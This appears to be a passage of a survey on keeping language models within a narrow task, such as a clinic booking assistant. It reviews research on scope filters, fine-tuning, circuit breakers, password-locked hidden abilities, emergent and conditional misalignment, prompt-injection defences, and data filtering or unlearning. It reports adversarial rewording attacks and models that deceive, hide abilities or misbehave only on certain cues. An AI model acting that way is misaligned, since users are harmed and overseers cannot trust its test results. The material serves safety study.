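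The results were weaker on JailbreakBench, an external public test set that mixes harmless prompts with attempts to extract forbidden content. The model that reads both texts together caught 68% of the attempts, and 76% of its alarms were correct. The other model did better, with an F1 score of 0.83 against 0.72.

A filter can miss an off-topic message or raise a false alarm by rejecting a proper one. The operator sets a threshold for the estimated probability that a message is off-topic, and a lower threshold stops more off-topic messages but also more proper ones. Chua and colleagues report that the agency's teams usually chose thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6.

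False alarms are also a bigger problem in use than test results indicate, because most users of a booking assistant want to book something. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 messages to the clinic are off-topic, and that the filter catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It blocks 198 off-topic messages and 98 proper requests from patients, so a third of its alarms are false. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of message, 99% of the same filter's alarms would be correct.

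Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, built a filter that uses a model's internal activity as it processes a message. Sparse autoencoders, a type of auxiliary network, break this activity into features, many of which people can interpret, such as "terms related to acquisitions". The filter records the ten strongest features at each layer of Google's small Gemma 2 models. From in-scope examples alone, it learns which features tend to follow which from one layer to the next. A new message gets a high score if its sequence of features would be unlikely for an in-scope text. The operator therefore needs no off-topic examples, which would be hard to collect because there are endless kinds.

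Shaheen and Mendelson set the threshold so that the filter would catch 95% of out-of-scope texts, then measured how often it wrongly flagged permitted ones. With newsgroup posts as the permitted subject, the filter for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma wrongly flagged between 3% and 20% of posts when the out-of-scope texts came from three collections of short sentences and passages, but 62% when they were film reviews. The hardest test was CLINC150, a set of requests that covers 150 narrow tasks in areas such as banking, along with requests outside all of them. The false-alarm rate on this test was 83% for the same model and 48% for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma. An established method that compares a model with a fine-tuned copy of itself also had high false-alarm rates, at 56% and 64%. With so many narrow tasks, permitted and out-of-scope requests activate much the same features.

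Some errors occurred because the allowed and excluded topics overlapped. When Shaheen and Mendelson treated business news as in scope and technology news as out of scope, the stories that wrongly got through were often about technology companies' earnings. A person might have let them through too. The clinic's filter will have similar trouble with a patient who asks whether her pacemaker affects Thursday's scan. However accurate the filter becomes, the clinic will still have to decide whether it wants its assistant to answer her.

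### A boundary set by law

Sometimes a regulator sets the limits of a model's task. Under guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), software that gives a doctor a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction, especially in an emergency, counts as a medical device, while software that offers general information to support the doctor's own judgement may not. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) told GPT-4 and Llama-3 that they were not authorised as devices and explained what they therefore could not do. The researchers then asked the models for advice in five medical specialties, first about preventive care and then about an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or a stroke, and repeated each scenario five times.

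None of the final answers on preventive care contained forbidden output. In emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's did. Adding 48 examples of permitted and forbidden output from the FDA's guidance did not change the overall rates. Weissman and colleagues had also prepared a plea for help from a desperate intern to test whether it would lead the models to give forbidden output, but in most cases they had already done so. The study is small, with 25 emergency answers per model for each version of the prompt, and it used models from 2024. Weissman and colleagues also note that other ways of prompting might have worked better.

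All the advice was clinically appropriate. Much of it was what any bystander should do, such as calling an ambulance or giving naloxone after an opioid overdose. A model that kept strictly to its instructions would have withheld this advice, so the restriction could have done harm if it had worked. Operators can anticipate some of these cases. For example, the clinic's prompt could instruct the assistant to tell anyone who reports chest pain to call the emergency number, which would make that reply part of its task.

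### Is an off-topic answer harmless?

Most documented cases of company chatbots straying from their task are more embarrassing than dangerous. In 2026 people used Pepper, the support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, as a free coding assistant. A cybercrime lawyer interviewed for Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens* did not consider this hacking and compared it to taking too many free samples at Costco. Chipotle tightened the restrictions on its chatbot afterwards, according to CX Foundation (2026), but Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus was still doing unrelated work. The Information's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* describes a user getting the chatbot on Gap's website to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. Sierra, which supplied the software, apologised to Gap.

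The out-of-scope questions in Lei and colleagues' tests are exam questions, and a booking assistant harms nobody by simplifying a fraction, so one could object that such tests measure nothing important. Lei and colleagues reply that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control, which signals weakness where more is at stake. Zhang and colleagues' results support that only in part. Of the 50 apps they tested from OpenAI's store, 49 could do work from at least 15 categories, yet none carried out a malicious task that the testers asked for plainly. The refusals OpenAI had trained into the model held even though the apps' own limits did not. Answering an off-topic exam question is therefore poor evidence that an assistant will help with an openly harmful request.

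After adversarial rewording, 46 of the same 50 apps carried out a malicious task, which is better evidence that the narrow role adds no protection of its own. Few malicious tasks have anything to do with an app's purpose, so a working scope restriction would have stopped many of them without having to recognise them as harmful. Chua and colleagues tested this idea by pairing harmful prompts from three collections with randomly chosen system prompts. Their better filter, which was trained to judge relevance, flagged 99%, 97% and 86% of the prompts in the three collections as off-topic. The benefit shrinks when a harmful request falls within the task's subject, as a request to a chemistry tutor for help with a poison might.

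An off-topic answer can do harm even when it is correct. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, gives the example of an assistant built to explain the settings of a clinical research platform. If a user asks it for a diagnosis, even a correct answer could breach regulations or professional rules. Off-topic use can also raise the provider's computing costs. Zhang and colleagues report that in early 2025 users got a translation feature on the social app Rednote to perform unrelated tasks, and warn that people could run a business on such free access at the provider's expense.

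How much an off-task answer matters depends on what the restriction is for. A company that wants to avoid embarrassment and wasted computing can accept a 1% failure rate, but that rate may be far too high if the restriction is meant to keep a dangerous ability out of reach.

### Persistent users

A refusal rate is an average over many requests, but a person who wants one particular answer can keep trying. If a model refuses each attempt with probability *r*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

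1 − *r*<sup>*n*</sup>

If a model refuses 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. The chance falls to about 10% at a refusal rate of 99.9%, and to 1% at 99.99%. Among the closed models that Lei and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest refusal rate for reworded questions, 99.19%, which would give a 56% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Claude Opus 4.1's rate of 95.24% would give a chance of more than 99%.

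Real attempts are not independent, and assuming they are can overstate or understate the chance of getting an answer. A model might always refuse the same 99% of questions and always answer the other 1%. Its average refusal rate would also be 99%, but someone who repeated one question word for word would have a 1% chance of an answer after 100 attempts, the same as after one. Real users change the wording, learn from each refusal and share what works, so their later attempts may succeed more often than the average.

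Answering one out-of-scope question can also make a model less likely to refuse later ones. Lei and colleagues had several models play a human-resources assistant, a role in which they refused more often than usual. They first gave each model a reworded out-of-scope question that it was likely to answer, then continued the conversation. Llama-3.3 70B's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53% for plain out-of-scope questions and from 69% to 3% for reworded ones. Mistral 24B kept refusing plain questions, but its refusal rate for reworded ones fell from 93% to 29%.

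An operator can limit the number of attempts. At a refusal rate of 99%, ending the session after ten refusals cuts the chance of success from 63% to about 10%, provided the user can't open another session. The clinic can enforce this limit if patients have to log in, but a shop with an anonymous chat window will find it harder.

Adding a filter also helps, though probably less than multiplying the two rates suggests. Suppose the filter stops 99% of off-topic messages and the model refuses 95% of those that get through. If the two fail independently, one attempt in 2,000 succeeds, and the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 5%. But both judge relevance from the same words, so an off-topic message that looks enough like a booking request to pass the filter is also more likely than most to get an answer from the model. Training a model to keep to its scope may raise its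 refusal rate, but guaranteeing that it does so would require limiting what the system can output.

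## Does fine-tuning a model for one task make it narrow?

The clinic's software firm could fine-tune the model on booking conversations and polite refusals instead of relying on instructions. This can make a model better at its task and at refusing the kinds of request covered in training. But the unwanted abilities stay in the model, and the training can also change behaviour unrelated to bookings.

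### Answer or reject

Yunis, Huo and colleagues call this aim "scoping". In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2026), they define a scoped model as a function *f* that either answers a request *q* or rejects it:

*f*(*q*) ∈ *R* if *q* is relevant, and *f*(*q*) = ⊥ if it is not

Here *R* is the set of valid answers and ⊥ stands for a rejection. A model that gives poor answers to relevant requests also fails at scoping, so it isn't enough to sort messages correctly. In ordinary safety training, a model should refuse only a small share of requests, whereas a scoped model should reject almost all of them. No training set can cover everything a scoped model should reject.

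Yunis and colleagues used ten categories of task, including summarising, judging the sentiment of reviews, solving school maths problems and working out what a described program would return. In each experiment, they chose one or more categories as the model's job and used others as examples of requests to reject. They left the remaining categories out of training to test whether the model would also reject unfamiliar kinds of request. Most experiments used 2,048 examples to accept and 2,048 to reject. The models, from Mistral, IBM and Meta, were small, with seven or eight billion parameters.

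They compared a plain system prompt with four kinds of training. The simplest, supervised fine-tuning, minimises a combined loss:

*L*<sub>scope</sub> = *L*<sub>gen</sub> + λ*L*<sub>rej</sub>

*L*<sub>gen</sub> measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer on relevant requests, and *L*<sub>rej</sub> measures how far it is from "I cannot answer that" on all other requests. Yunis and colleagues set λ, the weight on *L*<sub>rej</sub>, to 1, so the two parts count equally. A λ near zero would barely teach the model to refuse, and a very large one could make a clinic assistant refuse relevant questions from patients.

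Preference training shows the model two replies to the same request, here a correct answer and a refusal, and makes the better one more likely. The answer is better for relevant requests, and the refusal is better for irrelevant ones. Yunis and colleagues used a common version called direct preference optimization.

A probe is a small, separate network that uses the model's internal activity on a request to determine whether the model may answer. Adding a probe does not change the model itself.

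Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024 to block dangerous requests, disrupt the model's internal processing of rejected tasks. Let *h*(*q*) be the list of numbers that represents a request at certain layers of the original model, and *h*′(*q*) the same list after training. The two parts of the loss are then:

*L*<sub>gen</sub> = ‖*h*(*q*) − *h*′(*q*)‖² for relevant requests

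*L*<sub>rej</sub> = max(0, cos(*h*(*q*), *h*′(*q*))) for all others

The first part keeps the representation of a booking request where it was. The second uses the cosine, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the representation of an off-topic request away from its original direction until the model can no longer use it. The model then often produces gibberish instead of a refusal. When Yunis and colleagues asked a model scoped to sentiment analysis for a letter to its younger self, the version with only a system prompt wrote it, while the version with circuit breakers produced a few words and then kept repeating "TV". A clinic that used this method would have to detect such output and replace it with the front desk's number.

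### Requests unlike the training examples

The table shows results for Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model on two jobs. The language job covered six categories, such as summarising and dialogue, and the rejected examples were maths and programming problems. For the maths job, the two groups were swapped. The unfamiliar requests were quiz-style questions and general requests such as recipes, which neither group included.

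| Requests refused (%) | Language job: proper | Language job: familiar off-task | Language job: unfamiliar off-task | Maths job: proper | Maths job: familiar off-task | Maths job: unfamiliar off-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10 | 70 | 42 | 16 | 33 | 28 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 95 | 28 | 0 | 99 | 52 |
| Preference training | 1 | 100 | 54 | 1 | 100 | 78 |
| Circuit breakers | 10 | 100 | 79 | 16 | 100 | 96 |
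| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7 | 100 | 54 | 26 | 100 | 64 |
| Probe | 19 | 100 | 91 | 4 | 100 | 93 |

With every training method, the model refused at least 95% of the off-task requests that resembled its training examples. Supervised fine-tuning did much worse on unfamiliar requests. In the language task, the fine-tuned model refused only 28% of them, fewer than the untrained model did with its system prompt. The fine-tuned model seems to have learned to recognise maths and programming problems, and to have treated everything else as part of its task.

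Supervised fine-tuning produced the best performance on the intended tasks. On the language tasks, it raised the quality score from 0.25 to 0.46 and almost never refused a proper request. Circuit breakers left the score at 0.25 because they preserve whatever the original model does with relevant requests, including its mistakes. The probe caught more unfamiliar requests than the other methods on the language tasks, but it also refused 19% of proper ones.

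The variety of rejected examples made a large difference. Yunis and colleagues spread a fixed total of 2,048 examples over more and more kinds of task. Circuit breakers rejected unfamiliar requests better than supervised fine-tuning when there were few kinds, but supervised fine-tuning became much stronger when there were many. The number of examples mattered less, since most methods worked fairly well with as few as 128. The clinic's firm would therefore probably gain more from a few hundred off-topic requests about law, homework, poetry and football than from thousands of requests for recipes.

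They advise starting with supervised fine-tuning or a probe unless varied examples are hard to get. Circuit breakers are difficult to tune because a small change in the number of training steps can change the results a lot, and the best layers to target differ between models.

A job can also be narrower than a whole category. In the extended version of the paper, Yunis and colleagues scoped a model to news summaries alone, so it had to reject other kinds of summary. The trained methods generally succeeded when the training data included these as examples to reject. Without such examples, supervised fine-tuning did worse than circuit breakers or a probe. The clinic's firm would therefore need to train on examples of the medical questions it wants the assistant to reject.

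### Adversarial prompts

Yunis and colleagues also tested the trained Mistral models against seven kinds of attack that try to get around the restriction by changing only the user's messages. In one, a second model keeps rewriting a request until it succeeds. The system prompt and supervised fine-tuning both did poorly, and preference training had many failures. Circuit breakers and the probe did better, though the probe again refused too many legitimate requests. One attack got past every method, but the resulting answers were mostly generic or unreadable. Yunis and colleagues conclude that "none of these methods are even close to perfect".

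A comparison of each model's internal representations before and after training suggests a possible reason for the difference. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training changed only the representations of the last part of a prompt. Circuit breakers changed them throughout, which leaves fewer places where the original behaviour can return. On unfamiliar requests, however, circuit breakers changed the representations much less.

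These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and the rewriting attack was tested on only ten prompts per category because it was expensive to run. Larger models did better in ordinary tests, at least between one and eight billion parameters, and the best closed models of 2025 refused most reworded off-topic questions without extra training by the operator. The ranking of the methods still matters to an operator choosing among them, because the method that produced the best booking assistant was among the easiest to bypass.

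### Why the ability remains

Neither part of the fine-tuning loss measures whether the model can still do a rejected task. Once the model reliably answers a request for a poem with "I cannot answer that", *L*<sub>rej</sub> is close to zero, and training has no further effect on its ability to write poems. The original weights didn't change in these experiments. The probe doesn't alter the model, and the other training methods all used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the existing weights and trains small additional matrices alongside them. Fine-tuning therefore suppresses the model's ability to do rejected tasks, and so do circuit breakers, even though they disrupt more of the model's processing.

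Training can hide an ability without removing it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models performed as though they lacked those abilities. Further training on a small number of good demonstrations often brought the abilities back, even when the demonstrations came from only part of the locked domain. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could judge the quality of answers, rewarding good answers also worked in many cases, though less reliably. Learning a skill from nothing would normally take far more data, so the abilities must have survived the locking.

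Greenblatt and colleagues built these models to test methods of finding hidden abilities, and they note that natural cases may differ. They locked the abilities deliberately, whereas an operator who trains a model to refuse poems isn't trying to hide anything. But both kinds of training reward a model for not showing an ability, and the ability remains available to anyone who can retrain the model, such as the software firm or someone who obtains the weights.

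Later work suggests that someone can bring back a suppressed behaviour by accident. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers fine-tuned three models on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. The models' replies to undisguised harmful requests became substantially more harmful, scoring between 0.20 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers first deleted weights involved in producing harmful answers and then fine-tuned the models, scores were 88% lower for Llama 3.1 8B but only 32% lower for the larger Qwen2.5 32B. Deleting weights therefore gave more lasting protection than a trained refusal. The clinic's firm could likewise weaken the refusals that the developer trained into its model by fine-tuning it on thousands of harmless booking conversations.

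### A specialist that keeps its general abilities

Developers can also deliberately weaken a model's refusals when they specialise it. GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's series of models for biology and drug discovery. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by training its general model GPT-5.5 further on life-science data, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). Scientists use the model for tasks such as analysing genomes and working out why a laboratory procedure failed. It scored 63.2% on a test of laboratory work, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5.

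OpenAI describes GPT-Rosalind-5.5's abilities outside biology as comparable to those of GPT-5.5. It considered them similar enough that it published no separate scores for them, though it reported that the model's cybersecurity abilities were at or below GPT-5.5's level. A drug company that buys access to GPT-Rosalind-5.5 therefore also gets a model that can write software and draft contracts.

Within biology, the specialist GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is less restricted than the general-purpose GPT-5.5. OpenAI trained it to answer sophisticated biology questions, including some that GPT-5.5 would refuse, though it should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. It also matched or beat GPT-5.5 on all but one of OpenAI's tests of potentially dangerous biological and chemical abilities. The exception was troubleshooting virology experiments, on which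 OpenAI had not specifically trained it. OpenAI classed both models' biological and chemical capability as "High", which is below "Critical".

OpenAI's main safeguard is to control who can use the model. It vets each organisation's purpose, governance and security, and monitors use afterwards. It does not run the automated monitors that block unsafe answers as its widely available models produce them. In September 2026 it ended the research preview and opened the series to eligible organisations worldwide, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026). It published a card for a successor, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on October 30. A label such as "life-sciences model" describes what a developer has added to a model, and gives a buyer no reason to think that any other capability has been removed.

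### Bad code and bad advice

OpenAI intended the changes it made to GPT-Rosalind, but narrow training can also unintentionally change a model's behaviour far outside the task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant always answered programming requests with insecure code. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the assistant didn't warn them about it. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

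*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that in the original study, Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected for interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two kinds of control model that Betley and colleagues also trained, one on secure code and the other on insecure code that users had requested for harmless educational purposes. Neither showed the effect in the original tests. Insecure code alone therefore didn't seem to be enough to cause it. The difference appeared to lie in what the examples implied about the assistant, which in the main experiment was quietly giving people something harmful.

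OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that training on wrong answers in any one of many fields, not just code, has the same effect. A version of GPT-4o trained to give incorrect advice on car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user wanted money quickly. Training on correct answers in the same fields did not have this effect.

That is reassuring for a clinic with good data, but real records usually include some bad examples. Suppose the clinic's receptionists often told patients that no earlier appointment was available when there was one. A model trained on those conversations would learn to deceive patients about appointments, and it might learn to deceive them about other things too.

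### Why the change spreads

A model could have fit the training examples in Betley's study by writing insecure code and behaving well everywhere else. In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues argue that models learn general misalignment more easily than this narrow behaviour. According to the summary in *Follow the Gradient*, models trained on different kinds of bad data develop a similar internal representation of general misalignment. This broad solution reaches a lower loss than a narrow one, is more stable, and has more influence on the model's predictions of pre-training text.

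That representation may be a feature OpenAI found inside GPT-4o, which it calls a "misaligned persona". The feature becomes more active after training on wrong answers. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Strengthening it artificially made the original model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. If a model has already learned something like a villain's character from its training text, making that character more prominent changes both its code and its financial advice. A model that behaves badly only in code needs the same change plus a condition that limits the change to code.

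In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrower solution by varying how the learning rate changed during training on risky financial advice. No schedule produced a model that learned the advice equally well and behaved noticeably better elsewhere. They tried this mainly on one model and one dataset, so a narrower solution might still exist. Their results also complicate the claim that good data is safe. When they trained models on people's answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, even the most up-voted answers caused some misalignment, though less than the most down-voted ones.

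### How common is it?

Results from 2026 are mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the finding that training GPT-4o on insecure code makes it misaligned. They then tested 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters, comparing versions trained on insecure code with versions trained on secure code. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned in both of two training runs, and three more did in one run. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67.

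Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. If *r* is how often a model misbehaved before training and *r*′ how often it did so afterwards, their measure is

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

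For example, a rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, half of the possible increase. Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, the results ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for the smaller Ministral-3-14B. Control models, trained on good answers to the same prompts, stayed near zero.

The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Schreiber and Goldstein saw a consistent effect only above 200 billion parameters, and the largest model that Domingues and colleagues tested has 70 billion. Their datasets also included other material besides insecure code, such as bad advice, which may affect smaller models more strongly. Both extremes in their ranking are also uncertain. Ministral lost almost seven percentage points of general ability, so part of its score may reflect incompetence, and the training method may not have affected much of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture.

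Schreiber and Goldstein think operators can mostly avoid misalignment by stopping training early, because the models learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, the model had learned at least 90% of the task before it became misaligned. In the other two, it had learned 75% and 87%. This only works if the operator tests for misalignment during training, which few booking firms are likely to do.

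### Remedies that hide the problem

OpenAI also reported that its misaligned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers on the test questions after fine-tuning on only 120 examples of secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, however, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in their own models and found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. Rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for differences in reply length.

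More seriously, Dubiński and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model can look safe in standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the usual test questions were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for answers in a format that resembled code, the rate was 25%. With GPT-4.1, the rates were at most 2.1% without the cue and 43.3% with it. Models trained first on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 good conversations showed the same pattern. Even the educational insecure code, which was harmless in the original study, made GPT-4.1 misaligned when the test prompts resembled the training prompts.

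Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that permits or requests the bad behaviour, so the model has less to learn about its own character. Dubiński and colleagues found that this also prevented misalignment in ordinary tests, but prompts similar to the added instruction could still trigger some. All three remedies reduced how often the models misbehaved, even with the cues present.

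Such cues are a particular problem for narrow deployment because most prompts the clinic's assistant receives look like its fine-tuning data, while a general assistant might rarely receive prompts that resemble its own. If the booking records had taught the clinic's assistant to deceive patients, a general safety test might miss the deception, which could then appear in ordinary booking conversations. The firm should therefore test the assistant with prompts that look like real booking requests, including some that ask about matters beyond the calendar.

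### Training a model that doesn't follow instructions

The case for training a model on one task is stronger when the aim is to defend against prompt injection. An ordinary assistant is vulnerable because it has learned to follow instructions in general. Jatmo, a 2023 method, avoids teaching this skill by fine-tuning a base model on examples of one task. A base model has been pre-trained but has not yet learned to act as an assistant.

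The clinic could use such a model to turn each referral letter into a one-line summary for the receptionist. The model should treat any order planted in a letter as more text to summarise. *DataSentinel* (2025) describes Jatmo as not vulnerable to prompt injection for this reason. That may be too strong, since pre-training data also contains many instructions and replies to them. But this approach differs from training a model to refuse. The model may still have many latent abilities, but it lacks the general tendency to follow instructions that would let a stranger's letter trigger them.

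The choice of starting model is central to Jatmo. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes a later test of the method on two small base models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. For comparison, the researchers used the same task data to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, which already followed instructions. They wanted to illustrate how vulnerable instruction-following models are, so they did not expect training on one task to protect a model by itself.

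Jatmo needs a separate fine-tuned model for every task, as *DataSentinel* points out. It also suits only tasks in which the instruction never changes and everything the model reads is data. The clinic's letter summariser meets that condition, but its booking assistant doesn't, because a patient who writes "move my appointment to Friday" is giving an instruction that the assistant should follow.

In later defences, developers try to keep this flexibility by fine-tuning a model on documents that contain planted instructions, so that it learns to carry on with its original task. One model can then do many tasks and still follow its operator's instructions. But it is again learning a habit from examples, and its developers have to anticipate the attacks it will face, much as the clinic's firm has to anticipate what patients will ask.

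## Can abilities that a task does not need be switched off inside the model?

Fine-tuning a booking assistant doesn't remove its knowledge of viruses. To remove that knowledge, a developer has to change the model itself. The developer can keep the relevant text out of the training data, train the model to store the knowledge in weights that are later deleted, or limit the computation the model may use on a request. The clinic's software firm can't do any of this to a model it only rents, so it depends on what the developer offers.

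### Leaving knowledge out

Data filtering removes text on an unwanted subject before pre-training, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), some with the filter and some without. They then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice exam whose questions are harmless in themselves, though answering them correctly is a sign of dangerous knowledge.

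The filter first flags any document that contains at least two of 6,178 terms, which a language model had picked out of papers on sensitive biology. A small classifier can then check the flagged documents and clear the harmless ones. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed everything flagged, which was 8.42% of the pre-training documents. Even the version with the classifier added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

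The larger drawback is that the filter removes some text by mistake. On a test set, the list of terms caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44% of the documents it flagged should have been flagged. The terms include "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine", which also appear in ordinary medical writing. O'Brien and colleagues chose to filter too much rather than too little. They saw no loss on tests of unrelated abilities, though they warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests don't detect.

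A model can score 46% on the multiple-choice test WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest answer, while random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore excluded 405 questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the strictly filtered one 35%. In a harder version of the test, where the model had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance.

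Filtering also held up well against retraining. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the sensitive papers, over about 10,000 steps, and the filtered models remained well behind the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands. They think the real obstacle may be getting good training data, and point out that the WMDP datasets and exams cost more than $200,000 to make.

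The clinic's firm would be more likely to retrain a model for innocent reasons. Circuit breakers scramble a model's processing of unwanted requests. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology, the protection from circuit breakers quickly wore off, but the filtered models' scores on sensitive biology didn't change.

Filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents can save some of the harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, with the aim of removing medical ability. Token filtering reduced that ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to other abilities. It also worked better in larger models. Their largest model had a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" on medicine, meaning roughly that an ordinary model would have reached the same level with a 7,000th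 of the computing.

### Unlearning after training

Filtering requires a developer to start again from nothing. Unlearning starts from a finished model and trains it further to lose an ability. Most methods minimise a loss of this form:

*L* = *L*<sub>sup</sub> + λ*L*<sub>ret</sub>

*L*<sub>sup</sub> falls as the unwanted answers become less likely, and *L*<sub>ret</sub> stays low as long as the model behaves normally elsewhere. Like the loss for training a model to refuse off-topic requests, this one depends only on how the model behaves now, not on how easily someone could teach it the subject afterwards.

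Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, set out why that matters. Let *S* be the model's score on the forbidden subject. One small step of fine-tuning changes it by about

Δ*S* ≈ −η ∇*S* · *g*

where η is the size of the step, ∇*S* is the direction in which changing the weights raises the score fastest, and *g* is the gradient of the attacker's training loss. Unlearning lowers *S* but puts no limit on *g*. Two models can therefore give identical answers today and still learn the subject at very different speeds.

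Li and colleagues took a model that had never seen any facts about 20 authors and used unlearning methods to suppress answers about them. They then fine-tuned it on other facts about the same authors. A measure of how much an attacker could extract rose from 0.032 to 0.257 with an unlearning method called RMU, and from 0.112 to 0.326 with another called NPO. These models had no old knowledge to recover, so the result shows only that suppression doesn't block new learning. Recovering old knowledge can be even faster, as a test on Wikipedia below illustrates.

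### Giving a subject its own weights

A developer who wants to remove a subject, such as biology, can also let the model learn it but control where in the network the knowledge goes. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this by deciding which weights each piece of training text may change. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant called selective gradient masking.

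1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for biology. Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads, which move information between words, and 64 of 4,096 hidden neurons.
2. A classifier sorts the training text into biology, text that is clearly about something else, and text left unlabelled.
3. The model trains on all of it, under a different rule for each group.
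4. After training, the developer sets all the reserved weights to zero.

| Training text | Weights used to predict it | Weights it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved only |
| Clearly not biology | General only | General only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The rule for biology text keeps what the model learns from it out of the general weights. The rule for text clearly about something else trains the general weights to work on their own, so the model can still be used after step 4.

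Unlabelled text may contain biology that the classifier missed, but an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption may limit the harm to the method. They trained a model so that only the word "California" was routed to one position in its internal activity. Afterwards that position also responded to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". They explain that once part of the network can predict a subject well, it also helps to predict related text that carries no label. This makes the errors on that text smaller, so the rest of the network learns less about the subject.

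Shilov and colleagues measured the effect by training a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and then removing Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish. This percentage was lower in larger models, although the largest tested had only 64 million parameters. With ordinary filtering, a model learns from all the text that the filter misses.

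The more realistic test used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. Biology made up 3.7% of the text, according to Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Shilov and colleagues compared their masking method with a weak filter, which dropped the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general ability, masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. It also preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. But masking slowed training on general knowledge by about 6% (5% elsewhere in the paper).

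Next they fine-tuned the models on a mixture of biology and other text until each was as good at biology as a model that had never lost it. The model that had unlearned biology through RMU needed 13 million tokens of biology. The masked and strictly filtered models each needed 92 million, and the weakly filtered model needed 85 million. Masking is therefore far harder to undo than unlearning and about as hard to undo as filtering, but it saves more useful knowledge than filtering when the labels are poor.

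### One module for each field

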